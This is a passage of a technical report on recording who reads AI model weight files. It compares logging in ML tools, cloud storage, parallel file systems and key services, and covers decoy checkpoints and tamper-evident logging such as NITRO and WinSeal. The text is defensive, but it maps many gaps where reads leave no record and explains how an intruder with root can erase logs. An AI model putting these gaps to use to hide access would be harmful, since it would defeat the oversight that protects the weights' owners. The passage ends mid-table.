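Ray runs a Python program across many nodes. It tracks jobs and tasks and saves each worker's output to a temporary directory on the node. These logs can show that a task called "load_model" ran on a certain machine, but they don't identify the model or, in most installations, the person who ran the task. Anyone who controls the node can also alter or delete the logs, and on a diskless node they disappear at the next restart.

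In most training jobs, the PyTorch library reads the checkpoint. Its standard loading function opens the file, rebuilds the weights in memory and returns them to the program without writing a log line. Some training scripts print a message such as "resuming from step 40,000", but that message comes from the researcher's own code.

Python's audit hooks, available since version 3.8, can fill part of this gap. They let an organisation run a small function whenever Python code opens a file. This function could add the job number and the model's name to each record, details that a kernel sensor often lacks. But libraries written in other languages can open files without triggering the hook, and the hook runs inside the researcher's own process. It therefore works better as a supplement to a sensor on the node than as a replacement.

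### Trackers, registries and hubs

A model registry is a catalogue of finished or promising checkpoints, each with a name and version number. Researchers use it to request specific versions, so it is the most natural place to record access to the weights, though products vary widely in whether they record it.

W&B (Weights & Biases) comes closest to passing the six-field test. Its audit log has an event for reading an "artifact", which is W&B's term for a stored file or model. The event can include the user, the network address, the artifact's full name and digest (a fingerprint of its contents), the time and the response code, but W&B notes that an entry may contain only some of these fields. W&B defines the event only as "Artifact is read", so a team should test whether viewing an artifact's page produces the same event as downloading the weights.

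On W&B's shared cloud service, the log requires an Enterprise plan and excludes open and public projects. On single-customer installations, W&B can copy the log to the customer's storage every ten minutes. These copies omit email addresses, which are available only through W&B's API, so an analyst may need a separate list to match user IDs to people.

MLflow, an open-source tracker and registry, has no comparable log. By default, an MLflow server accepts connections only from its own machine and does not require a login. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, administrators have to turn on logins, and every user can then read every model unless an administrator changes the default. The guide describes detailed permissions but no record of who used them. The server's ordinary web log records the address that requested a model version's location, but normally not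 the user name.

The route the files take also affects what the logs record. By default, MLflow sends files through its own server, which its documentation says makes access easier to secure and audit. The server fetches the files with its own credentials, so the storage system's log lists the server for every download, and only the server could record who requested the file. Many teams with large checkpoints will prefer to have the client get the files' location from MLflow and download them directly. This avoids the overhead of sending the data through the server, but the documentation says it may not be good practice for security governance.

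An upgrade can change what the web log contains. Since version 3.15.0, downloads from MLflow's web pages bypass the server when the files are stored directly on Amazon S3. An administrator counting those downloads from the server's log would see them stop after the upgrade, even if people were downloading as much as before.

Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, offers private storage to organisations. Its page *Audit Logs* describes a log, available on Team and Enterprise plans, of membership, settings, billing and changes to repositories. The page states that its list of event types is complete. The list covers deleting a model but not downloading one, so somebody can copy a model without leaving an entry in the audit log.

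Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan that exports one line for each download request, with the time, repository, response code and approximate location. The export replaces the user ID with a hash, a code that nobody can convert back. If an account's hash stays the same, an analyst can see that one account made 50 requests, but not whose account it was. The organisation could match some hashes to staff by asking each person to download a test file at an agreed time. The export also has no version column, so a request for an old, harmless checkpoint looks the same as one for the newest model in the same repository.

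Other registries also mainly record changes. GitLab's *Audit model registry changes* covers the creation and deletion of models and versions and does not mention reads. In the Databricks forum thread *How do we get user list who accessed/downloaded specific model*, AnkitShah asked who had downloaded a certain model in the past six months and could not find a download event in the audit log. A Databricks employee suggested two tables that show who interacted with a model, but conceded that they do not show exactly who downloaded it. A forum thread is weak evidence about the current product, but an investigator would ask the same question after a break-in.

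### Inference servers

Inference servers record more about model loading because it is a common cause of failure. vLLM, a popular open-source server for language models, normally prints its configuration at startup, including the model's name or path, and then prints how long the weights took to load. Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, lists each model with its version number and reports whether it loaded. Both can therefore supply the model version, the load time and the result of the load, and the log's location identifies the node.

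Neither identifies a person, because the inference server starts as a background service. The addresses in its later log lines belong to customers or gateways, and another program on the same node could open the weight files without using the server.

### Ten tools compared

The dates in the table are those of the documentation. The undated rows describe the software's general behaviour rather than a particular release, so an operator should test that behaviour on the installed version.

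| Tool | Recorded by default | Needs configuration | Needs a paid edition | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm (December 2025 and July 2026) | No job records | User, submit command, nodes, times, exit code; script and environment with extra flags | – | Files and models opened |
| Kubernetes (April and June 2026) | No audit events | User, request, object, time, address, response | – | File reads inside containers |
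| Jupyter (undated) | Server messages and errors | Web requests; files opened through the browser | – | Files that notebook code opens |
| Ray (undated) | Jobs, tasks and worker output, on the nodes | Copying those logs elsewhere | – | Model version; usually the person |
| PyTorch (undated) | Nothing about the load | A Python audit hook | – | Person and registered version |
| MLflow (June and September 2026) | Web requests, normally without a user name | Logins and permissions | – | Downloads straight from storage |
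| W&B (May and September 2026) | Artifact reads, on single-customer installations | Export for long-term storage | The same log on the shared cloud | Public projects on the shared cloud; reads outside W&B |
| Hugging Face (March and July 2026) | No audit log on free plans | Export to the organisation's own log service | Administrative changes; download requests with hashed users | Name of the downloader; model version |
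| vLLM (undated) | Model path, loading time, addresses of requests | Contents of requests | – | Person who caused the load |
| Triton (undated) | Model name, version and load result | More detailed messages | – | Person who caused the load |

Only W&B's log can fill all six fields on its own. It covers only activity that goes through W&B, so it doesn't record when a program opens the same checkpoint on a shared file system.

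### Why the trail is so thin

Many of these tools began as software for a single trusted user. A researcher running Jupyter or MLflow on a laptop has no reason to log in or to keep a record of which files they opened, and the defaults still suit that use. Ray is similarly designed for clusters where everyone who can reach the cluster is trusted to run code on it. Recent versions of Ray can require a token, but a token shared by a whole team doesn't show which member used it.

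The makers have also tended to add access control before audit logs. MLflow introduced role-based permissions in version 3.13.0, and Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* lists finer permissions for individual resource types, including model versions, in October 2026. These permissions reduce the number of people who can reach a model, but they don't record what a thief reads after stealing an authorized account.

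Existing logs serve other purposes. Slurm's accounting measures how much of the machine each group used, a tracker's records let a researcher repeat an experiment, and monitoring software finds faults. *eACGM* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) describes an eBPF tool that follows Python calls, PyTorch operations and communication between GPUs. In a test on two nodes, it detected injected network faults with 85% accuracy. For each Python call, the tool records the time and a thread number. This is enough to find a slow function, which doesn't require recording who owns the job or which model it loaded. Detailed telemetry from a GPU node can therefore be useless for investigating model access, even if it contains millions of entries.

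When a researcher's program calls PyTorch, PyTorch runs inside that program with the researcher's permissions. It has no protected place to write, so if its developers added logging, the researcher could edit the logs. Only the kernel, the storage system or a separate service can make a record that the researcher cannot alter.

Many of the remaining records don't identify a person when the work is automated. In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced service accounts for Enterprise organisations. These accounts are not tied to any individual, which Hugging Face's *Changelog* presents as an advantage because automated work continues when employees leave. That is a good reason to use them, and they are safer than running a pipeline with an engineer's personal token. But as with any shared account, the company needs another record of who started the pipeline.

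### One checkpoint load, step by step

In this invented example, a researcher named Dana Reyes wants to evaluate version 12 of a model called Orion. At 02:13 she submits a Slurm job from a notebook. The job takes eight nodes and uses Ray to start 64 processes. One process looks up the location of version 12 in MLflow, and PyTorch then loads the files from object storage. The company's MLflow server requires a login, but clients download files directly from storage. The table shows simplified versions of the lines each tool would write.

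| Tool | Log line | Fields it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Jupyter | No line about the job | None |
| Slurm | `48211 dreyes "sbatch eval.sh" gpu[812-819] 02:13:40 02:58:05 COMPLETED` | Person, source, a range of times |
| Ray | `job 01 task load_model node gpu812 02:14:06 FINISHED` | Time and source of the task |
| MLflow | `gpu812 "GET model-versions/get-download-uri?name=orion&version=12" 200` | Model version and source of the lookup |
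| PyTorch | No line | None |

An analyst can join these lines by node and time. Slurm assigned node 812 to Reyes's job during those 45 minutes, and a program on that node requested the location of Orion version 12. The joined record contains a person, a model version, a source and an approximate time. The action and the result are still empty, because no tool recorded a read of the weights. MLflow's code 200 means only that the lookup succeeded, and Slurm's "COMPLETED" means the script finished without an error.

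Slurm's usage data can help infer what belongs in the two empty fields, but it can't confirm it. If the administrator has turned on usage data, Slurm can report the average number of bytes that each process read. With 64 processes and an average of 31 GB, the job read about 2 TB, which is the size of the checkpoint. That supports the inference that the job read the checkpoint, but a job that read 2 TB of test data would produce the same figure. The byte count may also be far too low, because some loading software maps files into memory instead of reading them in the usual way.

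The join can fail in several ways. MLflow recommends putting a separate web server, known as a reverse proxy, in front of an installation that a whole team uses. Every line in MLflow's log may then show the proxy's address instead of the node's. If 200 jobs were running when a request was logged at 02:14, any of them could have sent it. Even with the node's address, the analyst could not tell apart two jobs sharing node 812, although a sensor on the node could separate them. The standard format of MLflow's web log may also lack a timestamp unless the system that collects the log adds one.

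Many research scripts contain the full path of a checkpoint, copied from a colleague's message or an earlier experiment. Such a script never contacts the registry, so MLflow would have no record of the access. Only Slurm and Ray would have records, and those would not include the action, the model version or the result. If Reyes had submitted the job through a shared pipeline account, the records would not identify Reyes either.

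Fetching Orion through W&B would improve the record considerably, because a single audit entry could contain Reyes's user ID, the node's address, the version's name and digest, the time and a successful response. The analyst would not need to join records, and a wrong clock on one node would not matter. However, W&B's client normally keeps a local copy of what it downloads, and a later job that opened that copy directly would not appear in the log.

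A model in service leaves different records. If Kubernetes adds a replica of Orion to meet demand, the Kubernetes audit log records the autoscaler's account, and vLLM's start-up messages give the model's path and load time. No person started the replica, so the field for the person has no true value. The deployment system should instead attach the name of whoever approved the deployment to every replica it creates.

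### Turning on and forwarding the existing logs

The easiest improvement is to turn on the recording features the tools already have. For Slurm, this means storing job records and scripts. Slurm also has a comment field, AdminComment, that only administrators can set. A scheduler plugin could require researchers to declare which registered models each job will use, and could write the declaration into that field. The declaration is still the researcher's own statement, but a job that opens an undeclared model is a good reason for an alert.

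On Kubernetes, a policy of a few lines records every request at the Metadata level. A company can add a rule that records the full body of requests to create jobs and containers in the parts of the cluster that can reach valuable weights. Kubernetes applies the first rule that matches, so the detailed rule must come before the general one. If MLflow sits behind a reverse proxy that handles logins, the proxy can log the user's name with each request, which fills the most serious gap in MLflow's web log without any change to MLflow.

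The quarterly test with a dummy file can also check these settings. The file should be a registered model that somebody loads both through the registry and from a hard-coded path. The analyst should then try to fill in all six fields. The test is worth repeating after each upgrade, since MLflow's changes to downloads could alter the result.

The next step is to send copies of the logs to a central service that researchers and the tools' own administrators cannot edit. The time available for this varies. Hugging Face's export returns at most the last 100,000 events, according to *Hugging Face Audit Logs*, a guide from the log-collection company RunReveal, so an organisation that produces 2,000 events a day would have 50 days to copy each one. RunReveal fetches new events every five minutes. Its guide lists each event's source address as a field, but Hugging Face describes the address as anonymised,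 so customers should check which they receive before relying on it.

W&B recommends that customers who need to keep logs for a set period regularly transfer them to long-term storage. If a request sets an end date or a limit on the number of entries, W&B returns the log in pages of up to 20,000 entries. A collection script that reads only the first page would silently miss the rest.

Kubernetes can write audit events to a file or send them to another service over the network. By default, the network method sends up to ten batches of 400 events each second, or 4,000 events a second. If a busy cluster produced 5,000 a second, the surplus would fill the standard buffer of 10,000 events in about ten seconds, and Kubernetes would then drop events. The security team should watch Kubernetes' count of export errors. When writing to a file, Kubernetes by default waits for each event to be written,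 which avoids this loss but can slow the cluster's control system.

### Individual accounts and a recording service

Better logs are of limited use when several people share one account. STIG View's *CNTR K8 000700* reproduces a US defence requirement for Kubernetes that stresses identifying the users associated with an event. Each researcher should sign in to every tool with the company's usual login. In MLflow, administrators can set this up by replacing the password check with their own function. Each automated pipeline should have its own service account, so that an unexpected read can be traced to one pipeline.

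Replacing shared tokens takes longer than changing a log setting, because somebody has to find them in old scripts. Some jobs will probably fail on the day the company cancels the old tokens. It makes sense to start with the accounts that can read the most valuable models, and to use the new logs to find which scripts still depend on those accounts.

The most thorough remedy is a service between researchers and the stored models. It checks the person's identity, writes a record with the model version and source, and only then provides the files. MLflow's default mode can be the basis for this if a reverse proxy records the user. Commercial registries offer something similar. For example, two settings redirect Hugging Face's standard software to Cloudsmith's registry, so researchers can keep using that software and barely change their code.

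Sending all the data through one service can require a lot of bandwidth. ByteDance's evaluation and training jobs resharded checkpoints about 190 times a day. If each resharding had moved 2 TB, a single service would have had to carry 380 TB a day, an average of 35 gigabits a second and much more at busy times. According to MLflow, large transfers through its server can also exceed a time limit and fail.

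In a lighter design, the service records the request and returns a presigned URL, a temporary link that lets the holder download a particular file directly from storage. Releasebot lists a mode of this kind in MLflow 3.18.0, released on 4 November 2026. The service's log records who requested the link, but the storage system's log is needed to establish whether anyone used it. Since the link works for anyone who has it, it should expire within minutes, and the two logs should share an identifier.

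Either design produces a complete record only if the files can't be reached any other way. The company has to withdraw researchers' direct storage credentials, which will break scripts with hard-coded paths. Experiments created before a change to MLflow's settings keep their old storage locations, and clients continue to download from them directly, so changing the settings is not enough. MLflow can reject new model versions whose files are outside an approved location, which stops the problem from growing while the team moves the older checkpoints.

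A recording service works well with an object store, because every download is a separate request. It works badly with a parallel file system, because once a node has mounted the file system, any program with the right permissions can open the weights as ordinary files without going through the registry or a service in front of it.

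## Logging reads of weight files in storage

A program that skips the registry, such as a training script, notebook or copy command, still reads the weights from the central store unless its node already has a copy. The storage system can log that read even if the node has no sensor. Storage is probably the best place to start logging for model weights, although NIST's draft overlay gives it a low priority for logging.

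A company could easily overlook logging reads of its weight files. RAND's *Security Controls Related to Model Weights* lists 19 measures for deployed models, including encryption, role-based access and isolated storage, but not the logging of reads. A company that followed the whole list could still have its weights stolen by someone with valid access and have no record of the theft.

### Object stores

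The three largest cloud providers can log every read of an object, but none of them keeps these logs until the customer turns them on.

AWS's *Logging data events* explains that CloudTrail, the AWS audit service, doesn't log object reads by default and charges extra to log them. CloudTrail keeps a free 90-day history of other activity, such as the creation of storage buckets, but this history doesn't include reads, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a page of security advice, recommends logging reads for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data.

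CloudTrail's price for logging these events is low, listed by AWS at $0.10 per 100,000, and customers can limit the log to certain buckets or operations. The events also go to EventBridge, which can trigger actions when they arrive, so a company can set up an alert for reads of a particular checkpoint. If a job in one AWS account reads weights that belong to another, CloudTrail can deliver the record to both accounts. A company can therefore keep its weights, and the log of who read them, in an account that its researchers don't administer.

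Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* describes a similar log, also off by default, that has two gaps that matter in an investigation. It doesn't cover publicly accessible objects, and it leaves out the user's email and network address for some browser downloads. Copying an object within Google's cloud produces one log entry for the read and one for the write, and the read entry can include the destination bucket's name. A sensor on a GPU node would miss such a copy because the data never reaches the node.

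An article from the Cloud Security Alliance criticises Google for logging many kinds of access, including reading and downloading a file, as the same "Object Get" event. For weights, the difference between reading and downloading matters little, since both send the contents to the requester. It matters more whether the log separates downloads from requests for only the file's size or date.

Azure's log has the most useful fields for measuring a theft. It records the requester, network address, object, result, number of bytes returned and the part of the file requested, according to Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference*. But Azure doesn't store any of this until an administrator creates a "diagnostic setting", as Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* explains.

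Whether Azure's log identifies a person depends on how they signed in. Some programs use a shared account key or a SAS token, a string that gives its holder temporary access. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* warns that neither identifies an individual. The log does contain a fingerprint of each SAS token, so a company that issues a separate token for each job and keeps a list of the fingerprints can trace a read to the job. Microsoft recommends using its Entra ID login service instead and blocking the other methods.

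On all three clouds, a job may also read the weights with a node or service account credential. The record then identifies that credential, and investigators have to get the researcher's name from the scheduler.

### Parallel file systems

Lustre is an open-source parallel file system common on supercomputers. To read a file, a node first sends an open request to a metadata server, which checks permissions and returns the locations of the file's pieces. The node then fetches the pieces directly from other servers.

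Buisson's *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (2017) describes how to turn the metadata server's list of changes into an audit log. The additions to the list include numeric user and group IDs, the node's address, and events for opening a file, closing it and failing to get access. All the records are in one place, and a separate machine can collect them. But because the file data comes from other servers, the log can't show whether a program read the first kilobyte of a checkpoint file or all of it.

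A sample record from Buisson identifies the file by a numeric code instead of its path. The collecting software should look up the path immediately, because an analyst may not be able to after somebody deletes the file. The sample shows a refused attempt to open a file. Lustre does not record refused attempts by default, but logging them is worthwhile for weight files, where refusals should be rare and each one deserves an explanation.

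The node's address is usually better evidence than the user number, because in a basic Lustre installation the node sends the user number, and anyone with root on the node can act as any user. Lustre also supports Kerberos, which verifies users' identities cryptographically, but an intruder with root may still be able to use the credentials of people working on that node.

In Buisson's test, reading 10,000 files added 20,000 log entries of about 125 bytes each. When 32 nodes sent the metadata server as many requests as it could handle, the log file became the bottleneck, and Buisson suggests moving it to a separate device or into memory. Loading weights should not cause this problem because it involves opening only a few hundred large files, but reading training data stored as millions of small files might. Lustre can limit auditing to chosen groups of nodes, and a company could also keep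 its weights on a separate file system and audit only that system.

IBM Storage Scale has built-in file audit logging. According to IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging*, it captures every access, including by root, and can cover all or part of a file system. It writes new entries to append-only log files, and older log files cannot be changed for a set period.

The node that carries out an operation also generates the record of it, and IBM notes that each node is probably writing its own log at any given time. This is a weakness if GPU nodes mount the file system directly, because the record of a read then starts on a machine that an intruder may control. In Lustre, the record starts on a central server instead.

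The fields in IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging* include the path, the node and, for network shares, the client's address. No event records the read itself. According to IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions*, an "OPEN" event covers opening a file for reading, writing or creation, and even a command that lists a file's attributes can produce one.

IBM found that in one release of its software, only events from the file system's manager node reached the audit log. IBM has fixed the fault, but at the time a test on the manager would have succeeded while the GPU nodes produced no records. The dummy-file test should therefore run from an ordinary GPU node. If the GPU nodes mount storage that belongs to another cluster, the administrator should also check that remote mounts generate events, because IBM's *mmaudit command* has a separate option to enable them.

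WEKA, a commercial parallel file system, marks the points in its log where events may have been lost, a feature worth copying in other products. An investigator who finds no reads of a checkpoint on a certain night can then tell whether the log for that night was complete.

### Network file shares

Smaller clusters often keep models on a file server that nodes mount over NFS, the usual Linux protocol for file sharing. By default, NFS has much the same weakness as Lustre, because the server accepts the user number the node sends. Many servers also replace root with an anonymous user. If a serving system mounts the share under one account for all its jobs, the log identifies only the shared mount.

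Some file servers record how many bytes were read from a file, a figure that parallel file systems lack. In Dell's *Isilon OneFS*, the server adds the total bytes read since the file was opened to the record when a program closes the file. If a program keeps a checkpoint open for a week, the server does not record the total until the end of that week.

Some storage systems may record nothing from Linux machines. Hitachi Vantara's *File system auditing*, from an older manual, describes NFS as a protocol the system can't audit. The administrator can either block NFS or allow it without any audit events. Since GPU nodes nearly always run Linux, a company that allows NFS could have auditing switched on and still have no record of nodes loading weight files over it.

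File servers may also merge repeated reads into one log entry. HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations* describes an interval during which reads of one file by the same user and address count as one. If the interval is six minutes or more, three reads in six minutes produce a single entry. An analyst could still tell that the user had read the file, but not how many times.

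| Storage | Reads logged by default | What the record identifies | Amount read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | No | Credential and address | Yes |
| Google Cloud Storage | No | Credential and address, with exceptions | In separate usage logs |
| Azure Blob Storage | No | Person or service with Entra ID; otherwise a key or token | Yes |
| Lustre | No | User number and node | No |
| IBM Storage Scale | No | Node and process | No separate read event |
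| Network file share | Varies | User number and node, or only a shared mount | On some products |

### A million records a day

Logging reads of weight files costs little because the reads produce few records, though cost is the usual reason for leaving read logs off. If a checkpoint consists of 500 files and 200 serving nodes each load it ten times a day, one record per file read makes 500 × 200 × 10, or one million records a day. AWS would charge $1 a day to deliver them. Lustre would record an open and a close for each file read, or about 250 MB a day and 91 GB a year, which a company with 200 GPU nodes can afford to keep for many years.

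An object store logs every request, so the number of log records rises if the loading software fetches each file in pieces. If a 2 TB checkpoint is split into 500 files of 4 GB, each file takes 500 requests at 8 MB per request. The daily total becomes 500 million records, for which AWS would charge $500. That is less than 1% of the cost of the nodes, which would be about $77,000 a day with eight GPUs per node at an assumed $2 per GPU per hour. Requests of 64 MB would reduce the logging charge to about $63.

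Searching the records can cost more than collecting them. For logs that analysts rarely need, Microsoft suggests keeping them in ordinary storage and paying for a query service only when someone needs to search them. AWS sells five-minute summaries of events, but charges for them on top of the individual events. The summaries are better for spotting trends than for finding out who read a file.

### Copies and caches

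The central log covers only reads from the central store, but serving nodes often keep a copy of the weights on a local disk to speed up restarts. If each of the 200 nodes fetched the files once a day and used its own copy for the other nine loads, the central log would contain 100,000 records instead of a million. It would not record the other 1,800 loads, or a thief reading a local copy.

Storage software can also keep copies of files on the node itself. Lustre's manual describes one such feature, the Persistent Client Cache. Weights already in a program's memory or on the GPUs produce no further file events, even when another node copies them.

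RAND advises companies to store weights on secure servers rather than on local devices. A company that needs local copies for speed can at least keep a list of them, delete them when the node switches to other work, and set the node's sensor to record file opens in the cache directory. RAND also recommends backing up the weights regularly. Each backup is another complete copy that needs the same attention, and it is often in a different system with its own log settings.

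### Logging the release of decryption keys

Encryption can provide a second record of access. The company encrypts each checkpoint with its own key and keeps the keys in a separate service. A node has to request the key before it can use the files. The service checks the requester's identity, logs the request and releases the key if the rules allow it.

This works only if the node itself decrypts the files. Many object stores encrypt files but decrypt them automatically for anyone with permission to read them. That protects against the theft of a disk, but an intruder with a stolen credential still receives usable weights.

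A key service normally logs the requester's identity, the key, the time and the result. The company's own software usually has to supply the purpose of the request. It can require a job number, check it against the scheduler and add it to the record. The key log should go to the same central service as the storage log. Azure's key service, for example, can stream its log to Microsoft's security monitoring product.

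With one key per checkpoint, the 200 nodes would make 2,000 key requests a day, compared with a million file reads. The two logs are also more useful together. A read without a key request may mean that somebody is copying encrypted files, which are useless without the key, or that the node kept the key from an earlier load. If a node requests a key but reads no files, that suggests it is decrypting a copy it already has. If local copies stay encrypted and nodes discard the key after each load, the key log will record the 1,800 loads that the storage log missed.

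The key log doesn't cover what happens after the service issues a key. The node can then decrypt any number of copies, and an intruder with root may be able to take the key or the decrypted weights from the node's memory without making another request. Cancelling a key prevents new requests but doesn't affect keys that nodes already have. Re-encrypting the central copy with a new key doesn't protect a stolen copy either. The key log is therefore best treated as a list of the nodes that could decrypt the weights and when each received the key.

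### Matching reads to approved jobs

Nobody can review a million records a day, but nearly all of them come from planned loads. The first step is to group the records by node, credential, checkpoint and time, which reduces a million file reads to 2,000 loads.

The next step is to compare these reads with a list of approved jobs. Each time the deployment system starts or moves a copy of the model, it can write an entry with the model version, node, service account and time window. A read that matches an entry on all four counts as planned, and analysts review the rest.

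The quality of the list determines whether this is practical. If 1% of loads fail to match because a replacement node started late or an engineer restarted something by hand, analysts have 20 cases a day, which take more than three hours at ten minutes each. If the autoscaler and repair tools also write entries to the list, and the failure rate falls to 0.1%, analysts have two cases a day.

Google's storage log makes the match easier because a program can attach up to four extra labels to each request, such as a job number, a ticket or a reason for the access. The program supplies these labels itself, so they may be false. But a recording service that issues presigned URLs can include the labels in the signature, so the person using the link can't change them without invalidating it. One label can hold an identifier that also appears in the service's log.

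If the log records the number of bytes read, that number is worth checking too. If an approved job should load 2 TB but the node read 4 TB, something read the weights twice, though the cause may be a harmless retry after a network fault. Microsoft publishes a short query that totals the bytes read from each storage container, and an analyst could adapt it to total them by node.

Matching works best for serving nodes, which load a few known models in predictable ways. Nobody will approve research jobs one by one, so the rule based on project membership is more practical for them. The company can keep the strict list for its most valuable models.

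If an approved job contains malicious code that reads the weights once and then sends them elsewhere, the storage log will show a normal load by an approved job. Only other evidence, such as outbound traffic, can reveal the theft.

### Decoy checkpoints

A decoy checkpoint is a set of files that looks like a valuable model but contains nothing useful. No job needs to open it, so any read is suspicious. Defenders can alert on every read without a list of approved jobs or a model of normal behaviour.

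Decoys are useful for catching an intruder who is looking around. If four of the 20 checkpoints in a store are decoys, an intruder who can't tell them apart and opens three at random has about a 51% chance of opening at least one decoy. An intruder who copies everything is certain to copy a decoy. But the chance is close to zero for an employee who knows exactly which version the company serves, so the absence of alerts is weak evidence that nobody read the real weights.

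A convincing decoy checkpoint needs a plausible name, size and number of files. Storing two terabytes of meaningless numbers would cost roughly $50 a month at typical object-store prices. The decoy should stay out of the model registry so that researchers don't load it by accident, and only a few people should know which checkpoints are fake.

Some legitimate programs read every file, including backups and the checksum comparisons that RAND recommends for detecting tampering. The company should suppress the alert only for the accounts that run these programs, and should still keep records of their reads, because an intruder could take over a backup account. The quarterly dummy-file test can include opening a decoy and measuring how long the alert takes.

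## Keeping evidence that survives control of a node

An intruder with root on a GPU node can stop the endpoint agent, change its rules or alter any log still on the node, so the node's records may be incomplete or false from then on. Investigators have to rely mainly on records sent off the node before the intruder could alter them and on evidence from other machines, such as logs kept by a storage server, which an intruder on the node cannot edit.

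### The gap between an event and a safe record

A sensor's record waits in one or more queues before it reaches a disk or a central service, and an intruder with root may be able to delete it while it waits. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, call this delay the tamper window. The last few records caught in this window are especially valuable because they may show how the intruder gained root.

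The researchers measured the window by noting the time and the length of the log once a second, then comparing each time with the timestamp of the last record written by then. Under heavy load, auditd and sysdig were between one and ten seconds behind. eAudit, the eBPF sensor that Sekar and colleagues built, was typically about 75 milliseconds behind. That is still too slow, because the fastest known attack they timed gained root and stopped the logger in 8 milliseconds.

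On a nearly idle machine, eAudit's average delay was almost 10 seconds, and a few delays approached 100 seconds. Each CPU core keeps recent records in its own cache and checks that cache only when it makes a system call, so an idle core can hold records for a long time. GPU nodes have many cores and make few system calls during the main computation, so a test under heavy load could badly underestimate this delay on them.

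Mishra and Sekar extended eAudit into WinSeal, in which busy cores empty the caches of idle ones. When the machine is quiet, a small background program triggers this every 2 milliseconds. The median window fell below 1 millisecond under heavy load and to 3.6 milliseconds on an idle machine, while average overhead rose only from 8.4% to 9.5%. The benchmarks made system calls far more often than most GPU jobs do, so overhead should be lower on a GPU node, but Mishra and Sekar did not test one.

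### Forwarding, write-once storage and silent nodes

WinSeal sends each record over an encrypted connection to a server where nodes can add records but not change or remove them. A company can do the same with its central log service by giving each node a credential that can only add records. The service should use write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date. The people who run the cluster should not also administer the log service, because otherwise an intruder who reached the management zone could erase the central copy too.

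Forwarding events quickly conflicts with batching them, which keeps a sensor's overhead low. A sensor can compromise by sending the most important events at once and batching the rest. eAudit already does this for a few kinds of event, such as starting a program or changing user. Mishra and Sekar warn that an intruder could still erase the records of reads and writes that explain what happened. On a node that can read model weights, file opens in the checkpoint directory should therefore also be sent at once.

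An interruption in an agent's reports is also evidence, so the central service can raise an alert when a node stops reporting while the scheduler still lists a job on it. If each of the invented company's 600 nodes with access to its best model restarted twice a month, analysts would see 40 interruptions a day. They could compare these with planned restarts and the management controllers' records to find the unexplained ones.

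Regular heartbeats do not prove that a sensor is recording, as CrowdStrike's reduced functionality mode shows. A stronger check is a scheduled job that opens the dummy file every hour, with an alert if the record does not arrive. The service can also compare the node's records with the storage log. If the storage log shows a node reading weight files but the node's sensor reported no file opens, the sensor has failed or someone has tampered with it. An intruder who controls only the node cannot change the storage server's log.

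### How NITRO reveals tampering

If the network fails for ten minutes, log forwarding stops and ten minutes of records stay on the node, where an intruder can reach them. Tamper-evident logging can reveal that somebody changed or removed those records, but it cannot protect them.

NITRO, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, starts with two secrets that the node shares with the auditor: a key and a "state" from which it derives later keys. It then does the following:

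1. It computes a tag from each new record and the current key. Nobody can compute the right tag without the key.
2. It combines this tag with a running tag that covers all earlier records.
3. It derives a new key and a new state from the old state, and overwrites the old ones.
4. From time to time, it saves an encrypted copy of the running tag with the log.

Adding record *M* changes the running tag from *T* to *T* ⊕ *G*(*K*, *M*), where *K* is the current key, *G* computes the tag, and ⊕ (XOR) combines two strings bit by bit. A second keyed function, *F*, turns the state *S* into three values: the next state *F*(*S*, 0), the next key *F*(*S*, 1), and the mask *F*(*S*, 2), which encrypts a saved tag.

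An intruder who gains root can read the current key and sign new records with it, but cannot reverse these steps to recover the earlier keys. The auditor has the original secrets and can recompute every key and the final running tag. If the recomputed tag differs from the node's tag, the log has changed.

The saved tags help an auditor locate the damage. If NITRO saves a tag after every 100 records and somebody alters record 640, the tags saved through record 600 still match, and those from record 700 onward fail. The auditor can still trust the first 600 records. NITRO encrypts the saved tags because an attacker who could read an old one could use it to make a shortened log look complete.

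Each CPU core has its own key, state and running tag, so cores do not have to wait for one another. This takes only 48 bytes of secret data per core.

### What the proof covers

Zhao and colleagues prove that the chance of an altered log passing the check is at most 1 in 2^τ, where τ is the tag length in bits, plus the chance of breaking either of the two keyed functions. NITRO uses 64-bit tags, so the first term is about 1 in 18 billion billion. Running a separate chain on each of 36 cores multiplies the limit by 36, but it remains negligible.

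The proof covers records from before the intruder gained root. It assumes that NITRO signs the records of the attack before the intruder gains root, that nobody can recover an overwritten key, and that the intruder could not read the kernel's secrets earlier. It does not show that later records are true or that the sensor captured every event.

NITRO also cannot prevent deletion. If an intruder wipes the log, the auditor has good evidence of a break-in but no record of which checkpoints the intruder opened. The company would have to assume that the intruder copied every model the node could reach, unless the storage log narrowed the list.

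Mishra and Sekar also point out that NITRO protects the order of events on each core but not between cores, and that it does not tolerate lost records. If an overloaded node signs a record and then drops it, the check will probably fail just as it would if somebody had deleted the record. A company that treated every failed check as an attack could get many false alarms from busy nodes.

WinSeal gives every record a sequence number, which determines the key that signs it. A lost record leaves a visible gap, and the auditor can still verify later records. To compute a tag, WinSeal treats the record as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at a point given by half of the key, and masks the result with the other half. By default, it starts a new series of keys every 65,536 records. With this protection on, WinSeal's average overhead was 15%. Mishra and Sekar reported 6%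 for NITRO.

NITRO is faster partly because it leaves signed records in memory for longer. It moves them out of each core's cache every 200 milliseconds and out of the kernel once a second. Mishra and Sekar estimate that NITRO's tamper window is a thousand times longer than WinSeal's. WinSeal is their own system, but NITRO's published settings do imply a window of about a second.

For an owner of model weights, forwarding logs promptly should come first, because it preserves the record of what the intruder opened. Tamper-evident logging is most useful as a backup during network outages. Both systems are research software, but they run on standard kernels with eBPF. The older systems KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 each work with only one old kernel version, so most current GPU nodes can't use them.

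### Sensors outside the operating system

A sensor that runs outside the node's operating system can keep working after an intruder gains root. The table compares four places to put one.

| Sensor | What it can record | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card with its own processor | Processes, open files and connections on the node | Some activity between scans; the contents of GPU memory | A supported card and a map of the node's kernel |
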